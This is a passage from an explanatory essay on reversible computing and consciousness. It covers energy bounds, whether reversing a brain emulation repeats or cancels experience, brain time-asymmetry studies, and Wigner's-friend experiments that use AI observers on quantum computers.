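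Cooling the machine doesn't avoid the Landauer bound either, unless its surroundings are already cold. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches with an estimated five times the minimum energy at about 4 K (−269 °C). The bound is 75 times lower at 4 K than at 300 K. But even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 K to a room at 300 K. The total of 75 joules cancels the saving exactly, and real refrigerators need more work than that.

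Leakage is the main problem for a slow electronic chip, because some current gets through transistors even when they are switched off. If a circuit performs f operations a second and leaks a constant power P, the heat per operation is

E = af + P/f,

where a measures the loss from resistance. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal. The table applies this to the wire from the earlier example, with one ramp per operation and an invented leakage of 10⁻¹² watts.

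| Operations per second | Heat from resistance (J) | Heat from leakage (J) | Total, relative to the Landauer bound at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻²¹ | 3,500 |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻²⁰ | 350 |
| 10 million | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 70 |
| 1 million | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 350 |

At its best speed, this circuit loses one-fiftieth as much energy per operation as it does at a billion operations a second, and slowing it further increases the loss. An emulation that needed 10¹⁵ operations a second could use 100 million of these circuits and consume 0.2 milliwatts. That is about 60 times the 3.4-microwatt minimum for conventional AND gates performing the same number of operations a second on random inputs. To get below that minimum, engineers would have to cut the leakage by a factor of about 3,500 and run roughly 6 billion circuits at 170,000 operations a second each. Frank knows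 of no law of physics that would prevent such improvements from continuing indefinitely.

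## Whether running a mind backwards repeats, adds or cancels experience

An emulation on a reversible computer would regularly run backwards, because that is how the machine clears its memory without erasing anything. Aaronson asks whether the emulated person would have the same thoughts and feelings a second time when the computer undoes a stretch of simulation, and if so, whether the reversal would make the second experience different from the first. He also asks whether there would be any experience at all, since simulating a brain and then undoing the simulation is only a complicated way of doing nothing.

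### What happens during the reverse run

In the reverse run, the emulation passes through the same states as in the forward run, but from last to first. Suppose the person stubs a toe in state 3 and remembers the pain in state 5. The reverse run reaches state 5 first, but the person still has the memory in state 5 and the pain in state 3. No state in the reverse run includes the thought "I'm running backwards" unless the person also had that thought in the forward run.

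A Toffoli gate is its own inverse, so a machine built from these gates clears each result by computing it a second time. An emulation on such a machine therefore repeats every calculation in the opposite order when it runs backwards, rather than just playing back a recording.

Nobody could find out what being run backwards was like by asking the person. In *Re: Reversible Computation and Experience*, a reply to Corbin's post, Hal Finney (2001) wonders how it would feel to have memories erased instead of stored, and sees no way to ask. After the machine has reversed a step, the person gives the same answer as if the step had never occurred. Asking during the reverse run wouldn't work either, because the question would change the emulation's state and prevent the machine from undoing the earlier steps correctly. Aaronson tells a story he heard from the physicist John Preskill, in which people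 ask a quantum computer whether it felt itself split into parallel copies while factoring a number. It replies that it might have known before, but now it can't remember.

### A second experience, or none

Corbin thinks a machine would be just as conscious while un-calculating as while calculating. Un-calculating is exactly what would happen if time were reversed, and he sees no standpoint from which anyone could tell which way time is really going. So "un-experiencing" something enjoyable would be as much fun as experiencing it. His argument also rules out pleasure turning into displeasure when it runs backwards. The reverse run repeats all the gate operations of the forward run, which supports his view.

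Jim Fehlinger (2001), in another reply under the same title, compared Corbin's idea to a scene in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. An emulated man called Paul counts "One. Two. Three." while a computer works out his states in reverse order. The computer has to begin with his final state, which already includes memories of counting. Finney (2005), in *RE: The Time Deniers*, points out that starting a simulation from its end is difficult in practice, because specifying the final state seems to take far more information than specifying the original one. The obvious way to get the final state is to run the simulation forwards first, and a computer that uncomputes has always done this. Its reverse run is therefore never the only time that an experience could have occurred, and what matters is whether that run adds anything to the forward one.

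The main difficulty for Corbin is that the reverse run swaps causes and effects. Functionalists define pain partly by its causes and effects, such as the injury that produces it and the cry that follows. In the reverse run, the machine computes the pain from a later state in which the person has already cried out. Chalmers's principle doesn't settle the matter, because the reverse run follows the inverse rules and therefore has a different functional organization.

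This is the best reason to think the reverse run involves no experience. Somers, the reader who invented Alice's Room, similarly suggested, in reply to another of Aaronson's readers, that reversing an emulation could be an operation on the person's state and not part of a conscious process.

It is hard to explain why only the forward run would produce experience. An ideal reversible machine has no friction to distinguish forwards from backwards. Its memories have a direction, because state 5 contains a record of state 3 and not the other way round, but that is true in both runs. Anyone who thinks the reverse run has no experience has to say that experience depends on the order of the states on an outside clock, even though the mind being run could never notice that order.

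Finney describes an especially awkward case, a person emulated on a Brownian computer, which steps back and forth at random. The person would think thought 1, then thought 2, then thought 2 backwards, then forwards again, and so on, but would afterwards remember a smooth series of thoughts. If the machine takes 505 steps forward for every 495 back, it crosses each point in the program about 50 times in each direction. If backward steps produce no experience, the person's consciousness would keep switching off and on without their noticing.

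In the same discussion, Robert Bradbury (2001) doubted that the Brownian computer is a good model of reversible computing, because its random motion is just a way of using heat in the material to drive the computation. Finney accepts that other designs exist, but the Brownian one works in principle, and some biological processing of DNA resembles it. That is enough to raise the puzzle, though a reversible chip driven by a clock would switch direction much less often.

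### One experience, or nothing at all

Perhaps the forward and backward runs produce a single experience. They contain the same states with the same memories, so the person could never tell them apart. In the comments on Aaronson's talk, a reader called fred argued that a conscious experience is more like an algorithm than an object, and that a billion simulated brains in exactly the same state would have only one experience.

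If the reverse run adds no experience because it contains nothing new, then a second forward run adds none either, even on an ordinary computer, so torturing an emulation twice in exactly the same way would be no worse than doing it once. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks we should accept that duplicates add experience, because otherwise we could not compare the morality of different actions.

The last possibility is that the forward and backward runs cancel and no experience ever took place. If a perfectly isolated quantum computer applied U and then U⁻¹, it would return to its initial state, and no later measurement of that state could reveal that the person had ever run. It may seem pointless to insist that an experience occurred if the laws of physics prevent anyone from detecting it.

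However, U and U⁻¹ cancel only in the sense that the final state matches the initial one. Someone who walks to a shop and back ends up where they started, but they have still walked. The forward run is also over before the reverse run begins, so if reversing it cancelled the experience, a later decision would determine whether an earlier pain had occurred. Somers's coin flip raises the same problem for Alice.

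This problem doesn't arise on Aaronson's view, because an emulation isolated well enough to be reversed perfectly had no experience to cancel. On a classical reversible chip, even the physical evidence that the two runs happened would survive.

### A proof left behind

Suppose a quantum computer emulates a mathematician alone in a room with written instructions to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. When she finishes, the computer copies her proof into blank memory outside the emulation and reverses everything else. She is back where she started, with the problem unsolved, but the computer still has the proof. This is Bennett's method of computing, copying and uncomputing, with the emulation as the working memory.

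Copying her proof is logically reversible, so giving an answer doesn't stop her from being part of a fully reversible process. Her starting state determines the proof, so the computer could run her again and use the new page to clear the copy. While the copy exists, the computer hasn't undone everything, because the procedure has left a proof where there was none.

Quantum mechanics also restricts the copying. Copying the proof doesn't disturb the mathematician if she ends up writing one definite proof, but if she is in a superposition of writing two different proofs, the copy becomes correlated with her state, and applying U⁻¹ no longer returns her to her initial state.

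The surviving copy of the proof is evidence that thinking took place. A long, correct proof is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, so anyone who found it could conclude that some process had worked it out. The evidence would be just as good if a conventional computer had emulated the mathematician and then deleted her, and nobody would take the deletion to show that she hadn't been thinking. But the proof doesn't show that she had experiences, because a theorem-proving program without any might have written the same proof. It also isn't evidence about the reverse run, which began after the computer made the copy.

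The copy creates a problem for the idea that the runs cancel. If they cancel only when no copy of the proof survives, then whether the mathematician experienced writing it depends on whether someone copied it afterwards. Suppose the computer keeps the copy for a year and then runs her forwards and backwards again to clear it. She has gone through the proof twice in each direction, but the rule implies that she never experienced any of it. If the runs cancel even when the copy survives, then nobody experienced finding the proof, although the same forward run would have been an experience if the computer had stopped there.

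### How much experience a long calculation contains

The choice of rule matters much more with the checkpoint method, which reruns segments of a calculation to save memory. Each level of the method replaces one run with three, two in the same direction and one in the opposite, so ten levels take 59,049 runs to cover 1,024 segments. If a run that makes a checkpoint counts as forward and one that clears a checkpoint counts as backward, forward runs always outnumber backward runs by one, in this case 29,525 to 29,524.

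Making or clearing a checkpoint involves both computing a segment and uncomputing it, so each of the 59,049 runs, including the backward ones, contains one forward pass and one reverse pass. The table gives new calculations of how much experience there would be, in segments, counting either whole runs or the passes within them.

| Rule | Counting whole runs | Counting the passes inside them |
|---|---|---|
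| Everything counts | 59,049 | 118,098 |
| Only the forward direction counts | 29,525 | 59,049 |
| Each distinct segment counts once | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Backward cancels forward | 1 | 0 |

The cancellation rule gives absurd results. If it counts whole runs, only the last segment is left, because the machine clears every other checkpoint as many times as it makes it. If each segment were a day in the person's life, the person would have lived for 1,024 days, almost three years, but experienced only the final day. Half-day segments would reduce this to half a day. If the rule counts the passes inside the runs, even the last segment cancels. Yet if a machine had enough memory to keep every checkpoint, it could take the person through the same days and the rule would count all of them, at least when counting whole runs. The rule measures what is left in memory, which is a poor guide to what happened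 during the computation.

Counting everything also has odd results. A bad first day would count about a thousand times as much as an equally bad last day, because the first segment runs 1,024 times and the last only once. Finney reports a proposal from a mailing list run by Wei Dai that each of us is in effect experiencing a moment drawn at random from all possible moments of experience. Under this proposal, moments that a computer executes more often are more likely to be drawn. A person on this machine would then be twice as likely to find themselves in the first half of their life as in the second, because the first half takes up two-thirds of the runs. Finney notes that the same reasoning might make it likely that we are running on a Brownian computer.

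John Eastmond, another of Aaronson's readers, imagined a quantum computer that applied U and U⁻¹ in turn for ever, without using energy. He argued that it couldn't be conscious, because if it asked itself what time it was, it could be in any of infinitely many cycles, and each answer would have a probability of zero. Aaronson had replied to an earlier version of the argument that infinitely many biological brains, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, would raise the same problem, and that the probabilities needn't be equal. Also, any clock inside the emulation would run backwards when the computation did, so it would show the same times in every cycle. This ideal machine would produce unlimited experience from a finite amount of energy if every segment counts, but only one cycle's worth if only distinct segments count.

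Counting distinct segments can still include experiences that the person doesn't remember. In *What we remember of our conscious experience*, Corbin (2001) quotes an example from Finney in which a computer simulates part of a brain before receiving the signals from elsewhere. It uses predicted signals, and if the prediction is wrong, it restores an earlier state and tries again. The discarded run may have included a moment of experience that differed from anything the person remembers.

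### Whether suffering can be undone

Aaronson suggests that killing or torturing a reversible being might do no lasting harm. On his account, a torturer could "uncompute" the torture itself, or "untorture" the victim, whereas restoring the victim from a backup would remove only the memories. If everyone on Earth were emulating the person by passing slips of paper, they could do this by passing the slips in the opposite direction.

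Aaronson makes a similar argument about Schrödinger's cat, which is supposed to be in a superposition of alive and dead. To prove that it was, an experimenter has to make the two possibilities interfere, which means bringing them to the same final state. Suppose operation U does this to the living cat and operation V does it to the dead one. Applying V to a dead cat and then U in reverse would produce a living cat. Anyone capable of the experiment could therefore revive the cat, so he doubts that it was ever "dead" in the ordinary sense and claims that the experiment involves no cruelty.

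The argument is much better for death than for pain. Death is bad largely because it takes away the rest of a life, and restoring the person gives that back. But pain is bad while it lasts, so if the cat died in agony before the experimenter revived it, the revival alone wouldn't make the agony any less bad. Reversal would cancel the pain only if it made it true that the pain never occurred.

Whether untorture helps therefore depends on what happens in the reverse run.

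| If the reverse run... | then untorture... |
|---|---|
| is a second experience | doubles the suffering |
| is the same experience over again | leaves the suffering unchanged |
| has no experience | leaves the suffering unchanged |
| cancels the first experience | removes the suffering |

Running the emulation backwards removes the traumatic memories in every case, which could prevent further suffering. But someone who thinks a second experience is as likely as cancellation has no reason to expect it to reduce the original pain. They could remove the memories more safely by erasing the emulation's current state and loading a backup, although this would release the heat that uncomputing is meant to avoid.

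At the workshop, people asked Aaronson whether destroying every record of an atrocity such as the Holocaust would mean that it had never happened. Many were surprised that he was willing to accept this. He explained that burning the books and silencing the witnesses would not be nearly enough, because the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth would still carry traces. Destroying every record would require running history backwards in the region around the Earth.

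A reader called Resuna thought it cowardly to argue that torture is real only if there is evidence of it. Aaronson replied that nobody has to be able to find the evidence. If a supernova destroyed the Earth and no aliens ever learned that people had lived here, human suffering would still have been real, because light travelling outwards would carry traces of it. He would call suffering unreal only where the laws of physics ruled out any trace, as when a quantum computer perfectly reverses an emulation. In that case he would say that there had only been a simulation of suffering, not that someone had suffered and it didn't matter. He added that if there had been victims after all, we could make it up to them by simulating them again in a state of great joy. That would compensate them for the pain without undoing it.

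Two other readers' comments show how hard it is to make morality depend on reversal. Daniel Freeman couldn't see how a copy of himself in a sealed, reversible simulation would experience a conversation differently from him. But he also thought that running a torture simulation on such a machine would be no worse than writing down its starting state. Both claims can be true only if reversibility can make real suffering morally irrelevant. Shmi Nux joked about a couple who mislay the encryption key they need to run a simulated universe backwards. On Aaronson's view, the people in it don't count as conscious while the couple can reverse the simulation, so losing the key could make the couple mass murderers.

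The opposing view is that suffering is bad when it occurs, even if someone later undoes its effects. Suppose kidnappers seize a man, scan his brain, torture him, and then restore his body and mind to exactly their earlier state. He has no injury or memory of the torture, but it still seems obvious that they wronged him. His pain was a result of what they did, even though it had ended by the time they finished. Judging only the final result would leave this out, because the world ends up the same as if they had left him alone and given themselves false memories of torturing him. It is likewise wrong to torture a dying person who won't live long enough to suffer any later effects.

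Aaronson's view needn't imply otherwise about John Smith, because restoring a brain doesn't bring back the heat and light that have left it. The disagreement is about emulations. Suppose a computer runs an emulation of John Smith being tortured for ten seconds and saves every state, then later loads the saved states into memory in order. Many people think that he suffers when the computer calculates the states, and that loading them later adds no suffering because it involves no new calculation. Uncomputing the torture is more like the original run than the playback by that test, because the gates calculate every result again. Anyone who thinks it would be wrong to compute John Smith's torture a second time therefore has some reason to object to uncomputing it.

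## What brain recordings and quantum experiments can show

Nobody has built a reversible mind, so no experiment can yet directly test whether one would have experiences. Two lines of research come closest. Neuroscientists have measured how much a recording of brain activity differs from the same recording played backwards, and the difference usually shrinks when people lose consciousness. Physicists have run very simple "observers" on a quantum computer and then undone their observations.

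### How brain signals reveal the direction of time

Researchers can test whether a brain recording looks different backwards, as a film of a breaking glass does and a film of a swinging pendulum mostly doesn't. They sort the recording into a small number of overall states and count how often the brain moves from each state to every other. If moves in both directions are equally common for every pair of states, the brain obeys "detailed balance", and reversing the recording wouldn't change the counts. If the brain tends to go round in loops, say from A to B to C and back to A, it breaks detailed balance.

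The standard measure of the asymmetry is

S = Σ Pᵢⱼ log₂(Pᵢⱼ/Pⱼᵢ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the proportion of moves that go from i to j. Suppose a signal moves around a loop of three states, and 60 per cent of the moves between each pair go clockwise. Then S is (0.6 − 0.4) × log₂(0.6/0.4), or about 0.12 bits per move. If half the moves went each way, S would be zero.

Physicists call S a rate of entropy production, and neuroscientists often describe a signal with a high S as irreversible. Here "irreversible" means only that the recording looks different when played backwards, not that the brain has lost information, produced heat or undergone decoherence. "Time asymmetry" is a less confusing name for this property.

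*Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues, 2020) measured entropy production in 590 healthy adults. It used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to take readings from 100 regions of the cortex every 0.72 seconds, and grouped the readings into eight overall states. The brain broke detailed balance during rest and during all seven tasks, but only slightly during rest. Entropy production was 20 times higher in a task that involved moving parts of the body than at rest. It also doubled when people had to hold more in working memory, even though they made the same number of physical responses. When the readings were shuffled into a random order, the loops between states disappeared.

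Other groups have compared states of consciousness. *Non-equilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness* (2020), by Yonatan Sanz Perl and colleagues, used recordings from electrodes on the brains of monkeys that were awake, asleep or under one of three anaesthetics (propofol, ketamine, or ketamine with medetomidine). It also used fMRI of people in deep sleep and under propofol. Brain activity was closer to detailed balance in every state of reduced consciousness than in wakefulness. *Entropy production of Multivariate Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes correlates with consciousness levels* (2022) fitted a mathematical model to fMRI from people in different stages of sleep and found that the model's entropy production was high when they were awake. *Functional hierarchies in brain dynamics characterized by signal reversibility in ferret cortex* reports less asymmetry in ferrets during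 deep sleep than during active or quiet wakefulness.

The most recent of these studies uses a different test. At equilibrium, a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it will respond to a small push. The further the system is from equilibrium, the less accurately they predict its response. Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, fitted a model to each subject's spontaneous brain activity, gave the model a small simulated push, and calculated how far its response departed from the equilibrium prediction. They compared the result with the perturbational complexity index, an established marker of consciousness. Researchers obtain that index by stimulating the brain, for example with a magnetic pulse, and measuring how hard the resulting pattern of activity is to compress.

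In eight mice, the departure from equilibrium shrank as the anaesthesia became deeper. In 15 healthy people, five under each of three anaesthetics, it was smaller under xenon and propofol than in wakefulness, but not under ketamine. Those on ketamine didn't respond to the researchers but later reported vivid, dreamlike experiences. In this small sample, the measure perfectly separated recordings of people who reported experiences from those of people who didn't. Its correlation with the complexity index was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Among 17 patients with brain injuries, the departure was smaller in those who were unresponsive.

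These results suggest a connection between time asymmetry and consciousness, but not a simple one. People at rest in a scanner are fully conscious although their brains nearly obey detailed balance, and nobody supposes that they have a twentieth as much experience as people moving their fingers. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025), a review, lists psychedelics, sleep and anaesthesia among the conditions that reduce the asymmetry, yet people on psychedelics often have intense experiences. Ketamine moved the monkeys' brain activity closer to equilibrium but not the humans'. The monkeys may have been dreaming too, or the difference may come from the species, the doses or the methods.

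### Why the recordings don't settle the question

A conscious brain produces heat and erases bits, as it would have to if consciousness required them. But an unconscious brain also produces heat and loses information, and these studies don't measure heat or information loss. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues say their methods quantify departures from equilibrium and don't directly measure heat or work. Lynn and colleagues likewise distinguish S from physical entropy production, for which it is only a lower bound.

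That limit is extremely low. Lynn and colleagues found that each physical response, such as a button press, added about 0.07 bits to S. They note that the brain uses up to 20 per cent of the body's energy, which is up to 40 watts if a person uses 200 watts, Dyson's figure. At 300 K, 40 watts is enough to erase more than 10²² bits a second at the Landauer bound. The brain's heat also can't rise and fall in proportion to S, because a brain that gave off 40 watts at rest would then give off 800 watts during the movement task, four times Dyson's figure for the whole body.

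Averaging over large regions can also hide what happens at smaller scales. Every neuron that fires uses energy and follows a sequence that looks different in reverse, but the combined signal from millions of neurons may look nearly the same in both directions. So a low S doesn't show that little is happening in individual neurons.

Conversely, a system can have a high S while producing almost no heat. A planet that always orbits clockwise breaks detailed balance completely, although almost no friction acts on it. The lower limit on entropy doesn't apply here because reversing time would also reverse the planet's direction of travel, which a record of its positions leaves out. The same can happen in a reversible computer, such as a two-bit counter that goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and back to 00. Each state has exactly one predecessor, so the counter is logically reversible, and in principle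 slow hardware could run it with almost no heat. But it never takes any of these steps backwards, so Pⱼᵢ is zero for every step it takes and S is infinite. Lynn and colleagues remark that deterministic systems break detailed balance trivially, so they apply their method to systems that involve chance.

Time asymmetry therefore can't distinguish a reversible emulation from a conventional one. This argument appears to be new, but it relies only on the formula and the definition of an emulation. If engineers emulated one of the 590 volunteers in enough detail, they could also simulate the scanner and calculate S for the emulated brain. S would rise during the movement task and fall during rest, as it did for the volunteer. Replacing every AND gate with a Toffoli gate would leave the simulated recording unchanged. The formula also gives the same value for a recording and its reverse, because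 swapping i and j only changes the order in which the terms are added. S would therefore be the same for the emulation's forward and reverse runs.

A functionalist would also expect these findings. *The temporal asymmetry of cortical dynamics as a signature of brain states* suggests that when a brain area produces a highly reversible signal, it is processing little information. If anaesthesia and deep sleep interrupt the processing on which experience depends, they would reduce the asymmetry whether or not experience also requires heat dissipation. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to change how much energy a brain dissipates without changing what it computes, which nobody can do in a living brain.

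### Wigner's friend and Deutsch's reversible observer

Quantum experiments can at least vary the right thing, because they involve observers whose observations an experimenter can undo. The idea goes back to a thought experiment that the physicist Eugene Wigner published in 1961. Wigner's friend is in a sealed laboratory and measures a qubit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The friend sees one definite result. But Wigner, outside, applies the laws of quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory and concludes that it is in the state

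(|0⟩|friend saw 0⟩ + |1⟩|friend saw 1⟩)/√2,

in which neither result has happened to the exclusion of the other. Wigner suspected that quantum mechanics breaks down when a conscious being makes an observation. If so, the friend is right and the superposition never forms.

David Deutsch refined the thought experiment in 1985, according to *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (Zeng, Labib and Russo, 2024). In his version, the friend is an artificial intelligence (AI) running on a quantum computer, so an experimenter could reverse its observation exactly. Before the reversal, the friend sends out a message saying that it has seen one definite result, but not which one. The message is the same in both parts of the superposition, so it doesn't prevent the reversal. The experimenter then undoes the observation and checks whether the qubit has returned to its original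 superposition. If it has, the friend's observation didn't collapse the quantum state, even though the friend reported a definite result.

Like the mathematician's surviving proof, the message would be evidence that a computation took place, not that anyone had an experience.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Deutsch's test concerns a single laboratory. In 2018, Časlav Brukner, and separately Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner, extended the thought experiment to observers in different places. Building on their work, a group that included Howard Wiseman and Eric Cavalcanti proved in 2020 that a set of plausible assumptions about observers contradicts the predictions of quantum mechanics. Zeng and colleagues state the assumptions as follows:

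- Absoluteness of Observed Events: if anyone observes an event, it happened for everyone, and not only relative to that observer.
- Local Agency: a free choice is uncorrelated with anything outside its future light cone, which is the region that a signal travelling no faster than light could reach.

Together, these assumptions are called "Local Friendliness". In the simplest version of the experiment, Charlie is the friend, and Alice (here an experimenter, not the emulation in Somers's example) controls his laboratory. A source prepares two entangled qubits, whose measurement results are correlated. Charlie measures one of them and gets a result c, which is +1 or −1. Alice then chooses either to ask Charlie what he saw and record his answer as her own result, or to reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, including Charlie's memory of his result, and measure the qubit herself in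 a different way, with result a. Bob, far away, chooses between two measurements of the other qubit, with results b₁ and b₂.

Under Absoluteness of Observed Events, c has a definite value in every run, even in the runs where Alice wipes out all trace of it. Under Local Agency, that value can't depend on what Alice or Bob chooses later, and neither experimenter's result can depend on the other's choice. For each value of c, the possible values of a therefore have the same probabilities whichever measurement Bob makes. One can then write down a single set of probabilities for c, a, b₁ and b₂ together that agrees with everything Alice and Bob could measure. In each case,

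−cb₁ + cb₂ − ab₁ − ab₂ = b₂(c − a) − b₁(c + a).

Because c and a are each +1 or −1, one of the two brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The expression therefore cannot exceed 2, and neither can its average over many runs. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Physicists usually subtract 2, so that any positive value violates the inequality and the largest possible violation is 0.828.

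The inequality resembles those of Bell's theorem, which shows that no theory in which influences travel locally and measurement results are fixed in advance can match quantum mechanics. The Local Friendliness theorem replaces the assumption that all results are fixed in advance with the assumption that results someone has observed are real. Its assumptions are therefore strictly weaker, as *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* (2021) emphasizes, and giving one up is a more drastic step than giving up one of Bell's. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that the two theorems give the same limits when each experimenter can choose between only two measurements. With three measurements each, some correlations break Bell's limits but are compatible with Local Friendliness.

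Anyone who thinks that reversing an experience cancels it has to reject Local Friendliness, regardless of the experiment's result. If Alice's reversal meant that Charlie had never seen anything, then whether he saw anything would depend on her later choice, which would violate Local Agency.

The theorem doesn't define what counts as an observer. In the first experiments, the "friend" was the path of a photon, and the results violated the inequality. Few people would conclude from this that observed events aren't absolute, because it is much easier to deny that a photon's path observes anything.

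### A friend that can think

In *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2023), Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel tried to make that denial harder by proposing a friend called QUALL-E, a human-level AI running on a quantum computer. An ordinary AI program can run reversibly by Bennett's method, so QUALL-E's mind, if it had one, would be reversible. The experiment would need a human-level AI and a large, fast quantum computer. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

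The new theorem keeps Local Agency and replaces the other assumption with three about thoughts, which Kent (2023) quotes in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* from an early version of the theorem's paper. "Ego Absolutism" holds that my communicable thoughts are absolutely real, not just real relative to some observer or world. "Friendliness" holds that if an independent party shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine in open-ended conversation, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine. "Physicalism" holds that every thought depends on a physical process in a limited region of space and time, so it makes sense to ask whether the thought lies in the future of someone's choice. If all four assumptions are true, QUALL-E's thought "I saw +1" is a definite event with a definite location, and the inequality follows as before.

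Wiseman and colleagues used the word "thoughts" instead of "consciousness" because they expected it to be less controversial. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objects that people also have unconscious thoughts that affect what they say and do. In blindsight, for example, patients respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. Wiseman and colleagues defend Ego Absolutism by appealing to Descartes, who was more certain of his own thinking than of anything else. But Kent points out that this certainty extends only to conscious thoughts. An unconscious thought is just another physical process in the brain, and there is no special reason to regard it as absolutely real. He therefore proposes restating the assumptions in terms of conscious thoughts. He would also require the AI to show that it is honest, because someone could program it to converse normally but give random answers about its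 measurement.

This makes the theorem clearer but easier to reject, since the new version of Friendliness implies that any honest AI with human-level abilities is conscious. Kent calls functionalism a speculative starting point for a theory of consciousness, with no empirical evidence for or against it. He hopes for a simple mathematical theory identifying which physical systems are conscious, and sees no reason to assume that it would be consistent with Friendliness. It could imply that a friend in a superposition is unconscious, or conscious in only one part of the superposition. He thinks the proposed experiments can't be truly persuasive until a theory of consciousness has evidence behind it.

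Kent also finds a gap in the proof. Suppose that after the measurement there are two Charlies in the laboratory, one who saw +1 and one who saw −1, and that only one remains once Alice has acted. Each has absolutely real thoughts, so all the assumptions hold, but c no longer has a single value and the derivation can't begin. Kent argues that this could happen outside the many-worlds interpretation, in some theories with only one world, if matter briefly formed two half-density versions of Charlie. To exclude this case, the theorem must also assume that a person has at most one continuation at any time.

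Kent's comments on Physicalism are the most relevant to reversible minds. The evidence that experience depends on the brain is equally consistent with experience depending on the electromagnetic or gravitational fields that brain activity disturbs, or even on only the part of those fields that travels outwards for ever. Kent admits that this last possibility may seem fantastic and says only that the evidence doesn't exclude it. It is close to Aaronson's suggestion that a conscious system must leave permanent traces in the outside world. If either were correct, a friend in a perfectly sealed laboratory would have no experience while it was sealed.

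### Four small agents on a quantum chip

Physicists can begin before human-level AI exists. In *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, Laux and Cavalcanti (2026) built four very simple friends that record a result and then do something further. They ran each one on the IBM quantum processor ibm_marrakesh.

Each friend first copies the value of its qubit into memory with a controlled-NOT gate. The Reflex Agent then sets another qubit to match. The Guessing Agent always predicts that a second measurement will match the first. The circuit rotates the qubit by a known angle between the two measurements, so this guess is right three times out of four. The Betting Agent bets that the second result will be 1 and stakes an amount equal to its chance of winning: 3/4 of a unit if the first result was 1, and 1/4 if it was 0. The last agent plays the same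 game but always stakes 3/4. When Alice chose to reverse a friend, the computer undid all of these steps, including any guess or bet, before measuring the qubit.

| Agent | Two-qubit gates used when Alice reverses it | Violation predicted with simulated noise | Violation on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | 5 | 0.679 | 0.465 |
| Guessing | 7 | 0.666 | 0.435 |
| Always-3/4 | 7 | 0.676 | 0.378 |
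| Betting | 9 | 0.663 | 0.306 |

All four violated the inequality by many times the statistical uncertainty, which was at most 0.019. The agents also behaved roughly as intended. On the chip, for example, the Guessing Agent was right 71.5 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent in theory. Alice sometimes misread a friend's memory, which alone could produce a small apparent violation. Laux and Cavalcanti estimated that this error could account for a violation of at most about 0.09 for any agent, although they didn't establish a strict upper limit.

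In a simulation without noise, every agent produced a violation within 0.003 of the ideal value, 0.828, so guessing and betting don't weaken the effect in theory. On the chip, the violation fell as the agents became more complicated. Ordinary noise can explain this, because longer circuits have more opportunities for error. But Laux and Cavalcanti acknowledge that their data can't rule out an additional effect of complexity, since the more capable agents also needed larger circuits.

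These agents are very simple. The Betting Agent has a two-qubit memory and doesn't calculate odds, because the experimenters worked out its strategy beforehand and built it into the gates. Laux and Cavalcanti say that the agents don't meet the assumptions of the thoughtful theorem. The experiment also had loopholes. Local Agency applies only if Alice and Bob are too far apart for light to travel between them during a run. For the longest circuit, they would have had to be about 1.8 kilometres apart, but all the qubits were on one chip. The same chip generated Alice's and Bob's choices, so other events on it might have influenced those choices.

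### What a more sophisticated friend could establish

If engineers closed these loopholes and found the full violation with QUALL-E as the friend, they would have shown that a computation with all the abilities of a human thinker can run in isolation and then be undone, down to its quantum state. This would count strongly against Wigner's idea that quantum mechanics breaks down whenever something observes and reasons as people do. Anyone who accepted QUALL-E as an observer would also have to give up one of the theorem's other assumptions. A functionalist who believes in many worlds would give up Ego Absolutism and say that QUALL-E saw both results, each in a different branch.

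But the violation wouldn't show that QUALL-E had experiences. Alice and Bob only collect strings of +1s and −1s, and quantum mechanics predicts the same statistics whether or not the friend feels anything. Aaronson doesn't think consciousness causes decoherence, so he has no reason to expect quantum mechanics to fail for QUALL-E. He could say that if someone can reverse a friend's measurement, the friend doesn't take part in the arrow of time, and so isn't conscious and never observed anything. He would then reject Friendliness and could keep the other assumptions. Such experiments therefore can't refute him, although they would make his position more uncomfortable if QUALL-E described its measurement as convincingly as a person would.

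Failing to find the violation might be more informative. Laux and Cavalcanti suggest that new physics could appear as experiments progress toward a human-level friend. To detect it, researchers would need to compare each agent with a circuit that had the same number and arrangement of gates but did nothing resembling observation or choice. If the violation disappeared only for the agents, that would be evidence that observers are physically special. It would support Wigner and suggest that nobody can keep an observing mind in a superposition and then reverse it.

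Even this result would have no bearing on whether classical reversible computers could be conscious, because the experiment depends on interference between two versions of the friend. A classical chip can reverse its computation without interference, by returning its bits to their earlier values.

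## How much welfare a joule could support under each view

Experiments can't yet decide between the three views, so anyone who wants to know how much welfare a joule could support has to work it out separately for each. The views differ in how much a mind must erase. Let n be the number of random bits that a mind has to erase for each second of experience. Erasure is irreversible in the logical sense, and at the Landauer bound the least energy per second of experience is

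e = n kT ln 2,

where T is the temperature of the surroundings. One joule then supports at most 1/e seconds. A second of experience here means as much experience as a person normally has in one second, even if a slow computer takes a year to produce it. Nothing in the three views makes a pleasant second need more erasures than a painful one, so the same limit applies to happiness and suffering. The formula is a direct use of Landauer's principle, and the values of e worked out from it below are new calculations.

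### What a mind would have to erase

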